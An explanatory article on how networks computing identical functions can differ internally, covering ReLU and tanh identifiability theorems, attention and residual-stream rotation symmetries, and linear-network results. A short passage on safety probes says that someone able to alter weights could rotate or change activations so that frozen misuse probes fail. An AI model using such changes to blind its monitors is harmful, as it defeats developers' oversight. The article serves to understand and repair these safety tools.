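# How much freedom identical behavior leaves to a neural network's internal representations

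## What it means for two networks to behave alike and represent differently

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Two networks can produce the same output for every input while their intermediate numbers differ. How far those numbers can differ is mostly a mathematical question, but it matters in practice because developers of large language models now run safety checks on the intermediate numbers as well as on the text. Such a check works only as long as the same numbers keep the same meaning. This question belongs to the wider field of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of what a model has learned and why it acts as it does.

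### The parts of a network

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of layers, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, in which each layer maps one vector to another. For a given input to the network, the vector a layer outputs is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Each entry of the vector is the activation of one unit (or neuron).

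A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The matrix entries and the constants are the weights, which training adjusts. Much of the theory concerns one nonlinear function, the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(-3) = 0.

A network that chooses among options ends by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the logit of option i. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Two networks can therefore have different logits but identical probabilities.

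Language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a matrix and adds its result back, and a last matrix turns the final sum into logits for the next token. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because no ReLU acts on the stream itself, its representations can vary far more than those of an ordinary hidden layer without changing the network's behavior.

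### Tools that read activations

From here on, a reader is any tool that takes a model's activations as input and outputs information about the model. The simplest is the linear probe, which multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds the products, and compares the total with a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic probe averages the total over all tokens of the prompt, and an average above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Their best probes matched the performance of a second language model used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price.

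Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept in advance. Given an activation vector h, the SAE computes a code c = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and then approximates h as W_dec c + b_dec. The code has many more entries than h, and training pushes most of them to zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the columns of W_dec as a learned dictionary of directions, and the code as the amounts in which to combine them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given entry and try to name what those inputs share.

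Both tools consist of fixed numbers that refer to particular coordinates. A frozen reader keeps those numbers after the network changes, while a refitted reader is retrained on the changed network's activations.

### A network with two hidden units

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) has two hidden units, the first active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, with output weights of 1 and -1. Its output equals x for every x. For example, at x = 3 the hidden vector is (3, 0), and the output is 3 - 0 = 3.

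We can now swap the two units, along with their output weights. We then multiply the incoming weight of the unit that handles positive inputs by 10 and divide its output weight by 10 to compensate. At x = 3 the hidden vector becomes (0, 30), and the output is still -1 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3. The two versions also give the same output for every other input, so we couldn't tell them apart by testing their outputs.

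A rule that reads one network's hidden units can fail on another network that behaves identically. Suppose someone used the rule "unit 1 is above 1" to detect inputs greater than 1 in the original network. Applied unchanged to the new version, the rule misses x = 3, where unit 1 is at zero, and wrongly detects x = -3, where the hidden vector is (3, 0). Correcting for the swap alone doesn't fix it, because "unit 2 is above 1" is already true at x = 0.2. The correct rule is "unit 2 is above 10".

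*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses a thought experiment to argue that a right rule exists. Suppose two language models produce identical outputs on all inputs. Any property that shows in the first model's behavior also shows in the second's, so an ideal probe for the first ought to have a counterpart for the second. The counterpart may still need different parameter values, which someone has to find.

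### Four grades of identical behavior

"The same behavior" can mean several things, and the amount of internal freedom depends heavily on which one is in play.

Two networks compute the *same function* if their outputs are equal on every possible input. This is the strictest grade of identical behavior, and the two versions of the small network meet it. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes this from weaker kinds of symmetry that preserve only the outputs on some of the data, or only the overall training loss.

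Two networks are *the same on the data* if their outputs agree on a stated collection of inputs. If all the data are positive, the unit for negative inputs is never active, and its output weight can take any value. Setting that weight to +1 gives a network that computes the absolute value of x, which matches f(x) = x on all the data but has the wrong sign for negative inputs. Fewer data points leave more freedom. If x = 3 is the only one, the hidden vector could be (1, 7) or (40, 2), because some pair of output weights maps each of them to 3.

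Engineers who compress a model usually want it to give *nearly the same probabilities* as the original. The standard measure of the difference is the KL divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each option. It is zero when they agree exactly. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.2), it is about 0.037 with natural logarithms. Each term is weighted by p_i, so options to which the first network gives a low probability count for little. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, used this measure while deleting directions from the residual stream. At 10 percent compression of Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was 0.75 when they picked the directions by the size of the activations alone. It fell to 0.40 when they also considered how sensitive the output was, so the size of an internal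 change is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

Two networks behave alike in the loosest sense when they have the *same score*, meaning equal accuracy on a test. Two classifiers that are each right 99 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 2 percent of the inputs, and can assign different probabilities on every input. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), two networks learned the boundary of an ellipse with an accuracy of about 0.99 each, but the lines that their hidden units draw across the plane differ clearly in position and angle. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They obtained six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different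 functions. They compared the families using similarity matrices, which contain the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs, and found that matrices from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

The XOR result alone is not evidence that behavior only weakly constrains representation, at least for the strict grades, because networks from opposite families behave differently outside the task. (Theiss and colleagues have a separate result for networks that compute exactly the same function.) Much of the disagreement in this literature arises because theorems tend to assume the same function, whereas experiments on separately trained networks can usually establish only similar scores. Even close agreement on a test set may mean little more than that the test was easy, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, since unusual inputs tend to bring out differences.

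### The set of compatible representations

For a given architecture, layer, and behavior at one of the four grades, each weight setting that produces the behavior assigns a vector at that layer to every input. The set of compatible representations contains all of these assignments. If small differences in score are ignored, loosening the grade can only enlarge the set.

Two networks can behave alike and have different weights but the same representations. For example, if a network ends in softmax, adding the same vector to every row of its last weight matrix changes neither the output probabilities nor the representations in the layers before that matrix. The freedom in the weights therefore overstates the freedom in the representations.

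Six kinds of change can occur within the set, listed here roughly from mild to drastic.

| Change | What happens to the vector | Distances and angles between inputs | Where the output can stay exactly the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Entries trade places | Both survive | Layers that apply one function to every unit |
| Rescaling units | Each entry gets its own positive factor | Neither survives in general | ReLU layers |
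| Rotation | An orthogonal matrix multiplies it | Both survive | The residual stream |
| Any invertible linear map | An invertible matrix multiplies it | Neither survives in general | Layers with no nonlinear function between them |
| Added unused directions | It gains entries that later layers ignore or cancel | Neither survives in general | Layers with spare units |
| Nonlinear recoding | A reversible curved function acts on it | Neither survives in general | Networks whose later layers can undo the function |

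Some of the differences on this list are special cases of others. Reordering is a kind of rotation, if reflections count as rotations, and rotation and rescaling are both invertible linear maps. Two representations are linearly equivalent when a single invertible linear map turns the first into the second for all inputs. Adding a constant vector as well gives an affine map. Added directions don't fit this pattern, because they change the number of entries in the vector. For example, we could add a third hidden unit, ReLU(1000x), to the small network and give it an output weight of zero. The hidden vector at x = 3 then becomes (3, 0, 3000), and a unit with no effect on the output accounts for almost all of the distance between the hidden vectors of any two positive inputs.

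The architecture determines which changes are available. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that a linear change made before a ReLU has an exact linear counterpart after it only if the change combines reordering the units with rescaling them by positive factors. A rotation, for example, fails in the two-unit network. Before the ReLU, the two units hold (3, -3) at x = 3 and (-3, 3) at x = -3. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives about (4.2, 0) and (-4.2, 0), and the ReLU then sets the second to (0, 0). The same happens to every negative input, so no output weights can recover the lost values.

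The residual stream has no such obstacle. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that you can rotate the stream of a standard transformer by any orthogonal matrix, adjust the neighboring weights, and get the same output on every input. Training may still favor some of these equivalent networks over others. If all rotations were equally likely, the individual coordinates of the stream would have no special significance, but in trained models they do, according to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The study provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate.

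### Three views, and what hangs on them

The first view is that a function determines its network except for a few known symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves a version of this in which the only symmetries are reordering and positive rescaling. The second view is that one function allows almost any hidden representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found this for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*, where they could arrange the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. The third view is that this freedom exists, but training leads capable networks to similar representations anyway. Godfrey and colleagues discuss this idea under the name "Anna Karenina".

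Safety tools already depend on the answer. Google runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score a model's activations while it writes its reply. Suppose a developer updates such a model and its outputs stay the same on every test. If the first view is right, the old probe may still fail, as the two-unit rule did, but only in ways that the developer can list and correct for. If the second view is right, the unchanged outputs give no assurance that the probe still works, and anyone able to alter the weights could deliberately change the activations to make it fail.

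The third view is the most reassuring about ordinary updates, and some evidence supports it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested frozen probes for harmful requests on two successors of each base model, across four model families. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as they had on the base models, although the direction separating the two had turned by up to 35 degrees. A 35-degree turn still leaves about 82 percent of the signal along the old direction (cos 35° ≈ 0.82), which may be why the probes still worked. These successors came from ordinary training, though, and an attacker could choose a much larger turn.

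## The view that a function fixes its network up to known symmetries

In the two-unit network of the previous section, we could reorder and rescale the hidden units without changing any output. Theorems dating back to the early 1990s show that, for many networks, no other change to the weights leaves every output the same. The result extends to representations, because if two networks have the same weights apart from the order and scale of their units, their hidden vectors differ only in order and scale on every input.

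### Networks with tanh units

The early theorems concern tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that was standard in neural networks at the time. Because tanh(-u) = -tanh(u), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. So does reordering the units of a layer. Fefferman and Markel announced in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993) that a tanh network of any depth has no other symmetries, under mild conditions on its weights. Héctor Sussmann had proved this for one hidden layer in 1992, and Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) contains the full proof for deeper networks.

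The proof treats the output as a function of a complex number t. Fefferman and Markel use tanh(u/2), which has poles (points where it goes to infinity) at u = ±πi, ±3πi and so on. A first-layer unit that computes tanh((wt + θ)/2) therefore has evenly spaced poles, 2π/|w| apart. Their spacing gives the size of the weight w, and their position then gives the constant θ, except that the signs of w and θ could both be flipped. Second-layer units have infinitely many poles clustered around each first-layer pole, third-layer poles cluster around the second-layer poles, and so on. Someone who knew the function perfectly could count the layers from this pattern and then work out the weights, starting from the first layer.

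The conditions exclude zero weights and certain simple ratios between weights. They also exclude two units with identical incoming weights. The output then depends only on the sum of the two units' outgoing weights, so the function can't determine each outgoing weight separately.

For a layer of three tanh units, the theorem allows 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent versions, and no continuous path of equivalent networks connects them. The distances and angles between the inputs' representations are the same in all 48. A probe trained on one version and then frozen could fail on another only because the units are in a different order or have flipped signs.

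Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, trace the symmetries in these results to the nonlinear function. ReLU doesn't allow sign flips in general, but it allows rescaling because ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u) for every positive c.

### Reading weights from folds

The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet along folds, where some unit switches between zero and a positive value. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changes at a unit's fold by the unit's output weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. With incoming weights (3, 4), which have length 5, and an output weight of 2, the change is 10. Incoming weights (6, 8) and an output weight of 1 produce the same fold and the same change. So the function determines the product but not the two factors, which leaves exactly the freedom to rescale.

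Units in later layers have bent folds. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y) - 2). For negative x, the second-layer unit's fold is the horizontal line y = 1. From x = 0 it follows the line x + 2y = 2 down to the point (2, 0), then runs straight down. The fold bends where it meets the folds of the first-layer units, which shows that its unit is in a later layer. The slope of the middle piece is -1/2, which gives the ratio of the two weights, 1 to 2.

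Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to build an algorithm that only needs to query the network. It searches along lines for points where the slope changes, fits a plane to the fold at each point, and follows the fold to where it crosses others. They proved that this recovers the weights of almost any network in which the folds of every two connected units cross and every fold shows up in the output. In experiments they recovered first-layer weights very accurately, including for networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In the second layer the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. The algorithm fails when noise is added to the outputs, so it depends on having the function almost exactly.

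A fold alone doesn't show which side of it the unit is active on. ReLU(u) and ReLU(-u) have the same fold and the same change in slope, and differ only by the linear term u. The active side can usually be worked out from the next hidden layer, but the last hidden layer has none after it. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, by Moritz Grillo and Guido Montúfar, notes that the algorithm leaves these signs undetermined. The paper determines them for generic networks, a class that excludes only a negligible set of weight settings with special coincidences. Switching the active side of some units in the last hidden layer would preserve the function only if the leftover linear terms cancelled exactly, which doesn't happen with generic weights.

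Our two-unit network for f(x) = x is one of the exceptions. Both of its units fold at x = 0, where their slope changes of 1 and -1 cancel, so the function itself has no fold. We can move both folds to any point t without changing the function, since ReLU(x - t) - ReLU(t - x) + t equals x for every t. With t = 5, the hidden vector at x = 3 is (0, 2) instead of (3, 0), and no single reordering or rescaling of the units turns the old hidden vectors into the new ones for every input.

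### Which ReLU networks the theorems cover

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) showed that identifiable networks exist for every architecture with a single output, at least two units in every other layer, and layers that never get wider. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to order and scale, among almost all networks of the same shape. Each first-layer fold in this network has a chain of later folds bending along it, which identifies it as belonging to the first layer.

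Their theorem requires equal outputs only on a bounded open region, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) likewise assumes equality on a given domain. Such a region might contain every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. But it contains infinitely many inputs, so agreement on a finite test set, however large, doesn't meet the requirement.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) covered architectures in which every layer is at least as wide as the input. In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar removed nearly all the remaining width restrictions. They proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weight settings. Because the set is open, each of these networks stays identifiable if all its weights change slightly. To construct such a network,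 they gave each layer nearly parallel folds within a chosen region and made the next layer's folds cross all of them.

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output has 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 parameters and six hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 19. The six missing dimensions correspond to rescaling each of the six hidden neurons. Reordering the neurons within each hidden layer gives 3! × 3! = 36 versions of the network but doesn't affect the functional dimension.

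An open set can still be a small part of the whole, and Grillo and Montúfar say its volume is not well understood. Grigsby and colleagues have some evidence from small random networks. They drew 5,000 weight settings for each of several architectures and estimated how many reach the maximum functional dimension, as a network should if it has no hidden symmetries (any beyond reordering and rescaling).

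| Width of input and hidden layers | Four layers of weights | Six layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The share falls sharply with depth and rises when width and input dimension increase together. Large models are far deeper than the networks in this table and have far greater widths and input dimensions. The networks in the table were also untrained, so I wouldn't extrapolate from them to a modern model.

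The hidden symmetries are also less of a problem for readers than these percentages suggest. Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which they arise:

- A unit may never be active, so small changes to its weights do nothing.
- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, which makes the weight between them irrelevant.
- The vectors that reach a unit may all lie in a flat subspace, so that different incoming weights produce the same activation.
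- A later ReLU may erase differences that earlier layers created.

In the first three cases, a small enough change to the irrelevant weights leaves every activation unchanged. An earlier representation can change without affecting the output only in the fourth case.

### Freedom that remains when no unit is spare

Spare units don't explain all the exceptions in ReLU networks, although Sussmann's work on tanh networks suggests that explanation. Grillo and Montúfar proved that many ReLU architectures with at least two hidden layers have an open set of networks that can't be made smaller without changing the function, but whose parameters can still vary continuously in ways the known symmetries don't account for. Shrinking a ReLU network as far as possible therefore doesn't guarantee that its function determines the rest up to those symmetries.

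The construction relies on the outputs of a ReLU layer never being negative. Let a and b be two such outputs, and let the next layer contain the units u = ReLU(a + b + 1) and v = ReLU(a + 2b + 1). The inputs to both units are always positive, so both behave as linear units. We can replace u with u + 0.1v and adjust the output weights to compensate, because pu + qv = p(u + 0.1v) + (q - 0.1p)v. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix the two units in this way. This gives four dimensions of freedom, of which two are ordinary rescalings and two are new. With two or more outputs, a single linear unit can't generally replace the pair.

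This kind of freedom is mild. It mixes two entries of the hidden vector by an invertible linear map, so a refitted linear probe can recover anything the old one could. However, a frozen probe that relied on u alone would now read a mixture of the two entries.

Some exceptions to genericity are worse. Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that all compute min(0, max(y - x + 1, -y)) but differ in which folds come from the first layer. One has the first-layer units ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and another has ReLU(y + 1) and ReLU(-x + 2y + 1). At the inputs (-5, -0.5) and (-5, -5), the first network's hidden vector is (0, 0), while the second's is (0.5, 5) at the first input and (0, 0) at the second. A probe could easily separate the two inputs using the second network's first layer, but no probe of any kind could do so using the first network's. Such weight settings make up a negligible share of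 all settings, but this is only partly reassuring because training doesn't pick weights at random.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes every symmetry of generic networks in one class with two hidden layers, and gives an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two such networks compute the same function. It also constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not. Checking a network one layer at a time can therefore miss some of the freedom that its function leaves. This is a reason for caution about transformers, because the complete results for them cover only single layers.

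### The symmetries of attention

An attention layer lets each token collect information from other tokens through several parallel heads. Each head multiplies a token's vector x by the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query, a key and a value. The score between token m and token n is the inner product of m's query and n's key, (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the head uses to average the values. An output matrix then maps the average back into the residual stream.

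The heads' contributions are added together, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. Within a head, the score depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. We can therefore multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by a matching inverse, and the two cancel. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) have a score of 3 + 8 = 11. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, they become (2, 2) and (1.5, 4), and the score is still 3 + 8 = 11. The same cancellation works between the value and output matrices, because averaging over tokens commutes with a linear map. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall an earlier theorem that these are the only symmetries of a single attention layer, for almost all weights.

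Most current language models also use rotary position encoding, which gives the attention heads information about how far apart two tokens are. It splits the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then becomes x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. Because R sits between the query and key matrices, most of the changes to them that used to cancel no longer do. Suppose R turns the query by 90 degrees clockwise. The query (1, 2) becomes (2, -1), and its score with the key (3, 4) is 6 - 4 = 2. If we double the query's first entry and halve the key's, the query (2, 2) becomes (2, -2), and its score with the key (1.5, 4) is 3 - 8 = -5.

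A change to the queries and keys still cancels if it commutes with every such rotation. Within one pair of entries, the only invertible matrices that commute with them are rotations combined with a uniform scaling, which have two free numbers. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, a change can't mix them. A head with 128 entries has 64 pairs, so its query-key freedom falls from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128. Tran and colleagues proved that no other query-key freedom remains in a single rotary attention layer, again for almost all weights. The freedom between values and outputs is unchanged because the encoding doesn't change the values.

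They also write that they know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

### Rotating the residual stream

The changes so far all happen inside a layer. The residual stream also has a symmetry, mentioned earlier, that is easy to derive for models that use RMSNorm. Before each layer and before the final output matrix, RMSNorm divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Since a matrix always follows, we can multiply the gains into that matrix and set them all to 1 without changing the function. RMSNorm then keeps the vector's direction and rescales it by a factor that depends only on its length.

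Now choose any orthogonal matrix Q and change the weights as follows.

1. Multiply every token's starting vector by Q, so that the stream starts as xQ instead of x.
2. Multiply the output of every layer by Q before adding it to the stream. The running sum then remains a rotated copy of the old one.
3. Put Qᵀ in front of every matrix that reads from the stream, including the last one.

A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so RMSNorm divides xQ and x by the same number. The Qᵀ in the next matrix then cancels the Q, so every head and feed-forward unit receives exactly the input it had before, and the logits are the same.

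Stretching the stream along one coordinate doesn't work. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same length, so RMSNorm divides them by the same number. Doubling the first entry of each gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm then divides them by different numbers, and no fixed matrix can correct for that on all inputs. The whole model must also share one rotation, because the stream passes from layer to layer by plain addition and every layer has to add to it in the same coordinates.

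Tran and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the rotation symmetry holds only for models with RMSNorm. Models with the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, have the symmetry only after they are rewritten into an equivalent form.

### A count for an 8-billion-parameter model

We can estimate how much freedom these symmetries give a real model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. It has 8.03 billion parameters and 32 layers, with 4,096 entries in its residual stream. Each layer has 32 query heads, eight key heads and eight value heads, with 128 entries each, so four query heads share each key and value head. Because any change to a shared key must cancel against all four queries, we count the shared heads rather than the query heads. The theorems of Tran and colleagues assume that every head has its own keys and values. The same cancellations work for shared heads, but the proof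 that there are no others may not apply to them.

Each layer also has 14,336 feed-forward units. Each unit passes one number through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second number, instead of applying a plain ReLU. We can scale the second number by any nonzero factor and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the network's function, which gives one dimension of freedom per unit. The set of orthogonal matrices of size d has d(d - 1)/2 dimensions, one for each pair of axes.

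| Change | Calculation | Dimensions | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 | Rotates every vector |
| Maps between values and outputs | 32 × 8 × 128² | 4,194,304 | None |
| Rescaling of feed-forward units | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | None |
| Rotary maps between queries and keys | 32 × 8 × 128 | 32,768 | None |
| Total | | 13,072,384 | |

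The total is about 0.16 percent of the parameter count. Without the rotary encoding, the last kind of change would have as many dimensions as the maps between values and outputs. Tran and colleagues argue that losing the extra dimensions lets rotary models express more functions, and they offer this as a theoretical reason for the encoding's popularity. But in this model the loss is only about 0.05 percent of the parameter count, which seems too little to explain much.

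This count covers only the known continuous symmetries, and there may be others. If only the output probabilities have to match, we can also add the same vector to every row of the last matrix, which softmax cancels, and this adds another 4,096 dimensions. Because the count includes only exact symmetries, it leaves out multiplying the whole stream by a constant, which has almost no effect on the output. It would have no effect if RMSNorm divided by exactly the root mean square, but RMSNorm includes a tiny added constant to avoid dividing by zero.

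Of the four known kinds of exact change, only the rotation alters what a probe reads from the residual stream, and it preserves all distances and angles. The other three alter vectors inside the heads or the feed-forward layers, and their effects cancel before the layer writes its result. A probe inside a head has less protection, because any invertible linear map can act on the values and may change the distances and angles between them.

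A set of symmetries with few dimensions can still contain large changes. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the original direction, so a frozen probe would retain less than 2 percent of its signal. Anyone who has both versions of the model can easily repair the probe. Comparing the two versions' activation vectors on 4,096 examples determines the rotation Q completely if the vectors are linearly independent, and so does comparing their tables of starting vectors if the old table has full rank. Multiplying the probe's weights by Q then restores its original output on every input. Rotating an SAE's encoder, dictionary and output constant repairs it in the same way, without retraining.

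These theorems either compare networks of the same architecture or, like those for tanh, exclude networks with redundant units. A network with extra or duplicated neurons can vary much more internally while computing the same function.

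## The view that one function allows almost any hidden representation

The function a network computes restricts its hidden representations far less when the layers have spare units or no nonlinearity between them. Braun and colleagues worked this out completely for a linear network, then built similar examples from ReLU networks.

### Two layers with nothing between them

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a matrix W1 to get the hidden vector h = W1x, then multiplies h by a second matrix W2 to get the output. Together, the two layers multiply x by the single matrix W2W1. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the function the network computes doesn't determine the hidden vector.

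For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because W2Q⁻¹QW1 = W2W1. The network therefore gives the same output for every input, but each hidden vector changes from h to Qh. A ReLU between the layers would rule out most choices of Q, as described earlier.

Suppose the network has the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both matrices are the identity. The hidden vectors equal the inputs, so they are at right angles. Now suppose we multiply the first matrix by Q, with rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and the second by the inverse of Q, with rows (1, -9) and (0, 10). The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are about 6 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.99. The outputs stay the same. For the second input, the second layer computes 0.9 - 9 × 0.1 = 0 and 10 × 0.1 = 1, which gives (0, 1) as before.

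The new network's outputs for the two inputs differ as much as before, but someone who compared only the hidden vectors would conclude that it barely distinguishes them. The frozen probe "entry 2 is above 0.5" now misses the second input, where entry 2 is 0.1. A probe refitted with a threshold of 0.05 works perfectly, because Q is invertible and so loses no information.

### How far the hidden vectors can move

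Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how much information their hidden layers keep, a difference that invertible maps don't cover. Suppose the correct output is just the first entry of a two-entry input. One network copies both entries into its hidden layer and ignores the second entry afterward, while another copies only the first entry. A probe can recover the second entry perfectly from the hidden layer that kept it, but no probe can recover it from the other network's hidden layer, so refitting a probe isn't always enough. Lee and Kondor's thought experiment, in which every probe has a counterpart in a behaviorally identical model, avoids this problem only because it concerns properties that show in the model's behavior.

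Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of matrices that fit a dataset as well as possible. They divide the input space into directions that matter for the correct outputs, directions that vary in the data but don't matter, and directions that never occur in the data. The first layer can send irrelevant directions into the hidden layer, and even mix them with the relevant ones, as long as the second layer can cancel them. It can do anything with the directions that never occur.

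The formula puts two conditions on the hidden vectors of the data. Any linear relation between inputs must also hold between their hidden vectors, because the first layer is linear. For example, if x₃ = x₁ + x₂, then h₃ = h₁ + h₂. Likewise, any linear relation between hidden vectors must also hold between the outputs. Every arrangement that meets both conditions is possible if the hidden layer has enough units. When the inputs are linearly independent, the first condition has no effect, and the second only requires the hidden vectors to keep the information needed to compute the outputs.

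The elephant mentioned earlier comes from a task of this kind. Each of 16 items, such as a pea, has a random vector of 16 numbers as its input. The correct output is a list of 31 zeros and ones that gives the item's place in a hierarchy. For example, a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. The hidden layer has 16 units, so the activations for all the items form a 16 × 16 table. Braun and colleagues chose a picture of an elephant as the table, set the first layer to produce it approximately, and then trained both layers until the outputs were right. The similarity matrix of the resulting hidden vectors has a clear structure that comes from the picture, so a pea need not be closer to another plant than to a bird.

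### Four kinds of solution

Some solutions are much less arbitrary than the elephant. Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution by what each minimizes besides the error on the data. The size of a matrix here means the sum of its squared entries.

| Kind of solution | What else it minimizes | How far two such networks agree | Similarity matrix of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Same on the data | Almost free |
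| Least-squares | Size of the product W2W1 | Same function | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden vectors plus size of W2 | Same on the data | Fixed |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W1 plus size of W2 | Same function | Fixed |

In the first two rows, all least-squares solutions compute the same function, while general solutions can disagree on inputs with a component that never occurs in the data. Surprisingly, requiring the same output on every input does not restrict the hidden vectors of the data any further, and the elephant is possible in both cases.

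Both kinds of minimum-norm solution determine the similarity matrix of the hidden vectors but allow any rotation or reflection of the vectors themselves. In a minimum representation-norm solution, this matrix is the matrix square root of the similarity matrix of the outputs. Items with similar outputs therefore get similar hidden vectors, so in the hierarchy task plants are near other plants. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the hidden similarities also depend on similarities between the inputs. The two kinds coincide if the input data are whitened, meaning that the input entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

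This freedom affects any attempt to compare networks by their representations. Braun and colleagues moved networks from one solution to another by repeatedly adding small random changes to the weights and then retraining to remove the error. For least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start also soon failed. For minimum-norm solutions, the correlation stayed constant, but a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function.

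They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The accuracy depended more on the kind of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function. Least-squares networks gave the best predictions, even of networks with a different function, because their hidden layers carry irrelevant input directions along with the relevant ones. Predicting a least-squares network from a minimum-norm one worked worst, even when both computed the same function, because the minimum-norm network has discarded input information that the regression needs.

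### Why noise in the weights matters and noise in the inputs doesn't

Real networks don't usually arrange their hidden representations in arbitrary shapes such as an elephant, so something other than the function must be narrowing the choice. Braun and colleagues proved that orderly representations in their linear network neither generalize better nor cope better with noisy inputs, so those advantages can't explain the narrowing there.

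If we add random noise ξ to an input, the output changes by W2W1ξ. The expected squared size of this change is the noise variance times the squared size of W2W1. It depends only on the product W2W1, so all networks with the same function are equally sensitive to input noise. Least-squares solutions are less sensitive than other general solutions, but all least-squares solutions, including the elephant example, are equally sensitive. Similarly, the error on new data depends only on the outputs, and the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have almost arbitrary hidden representations.

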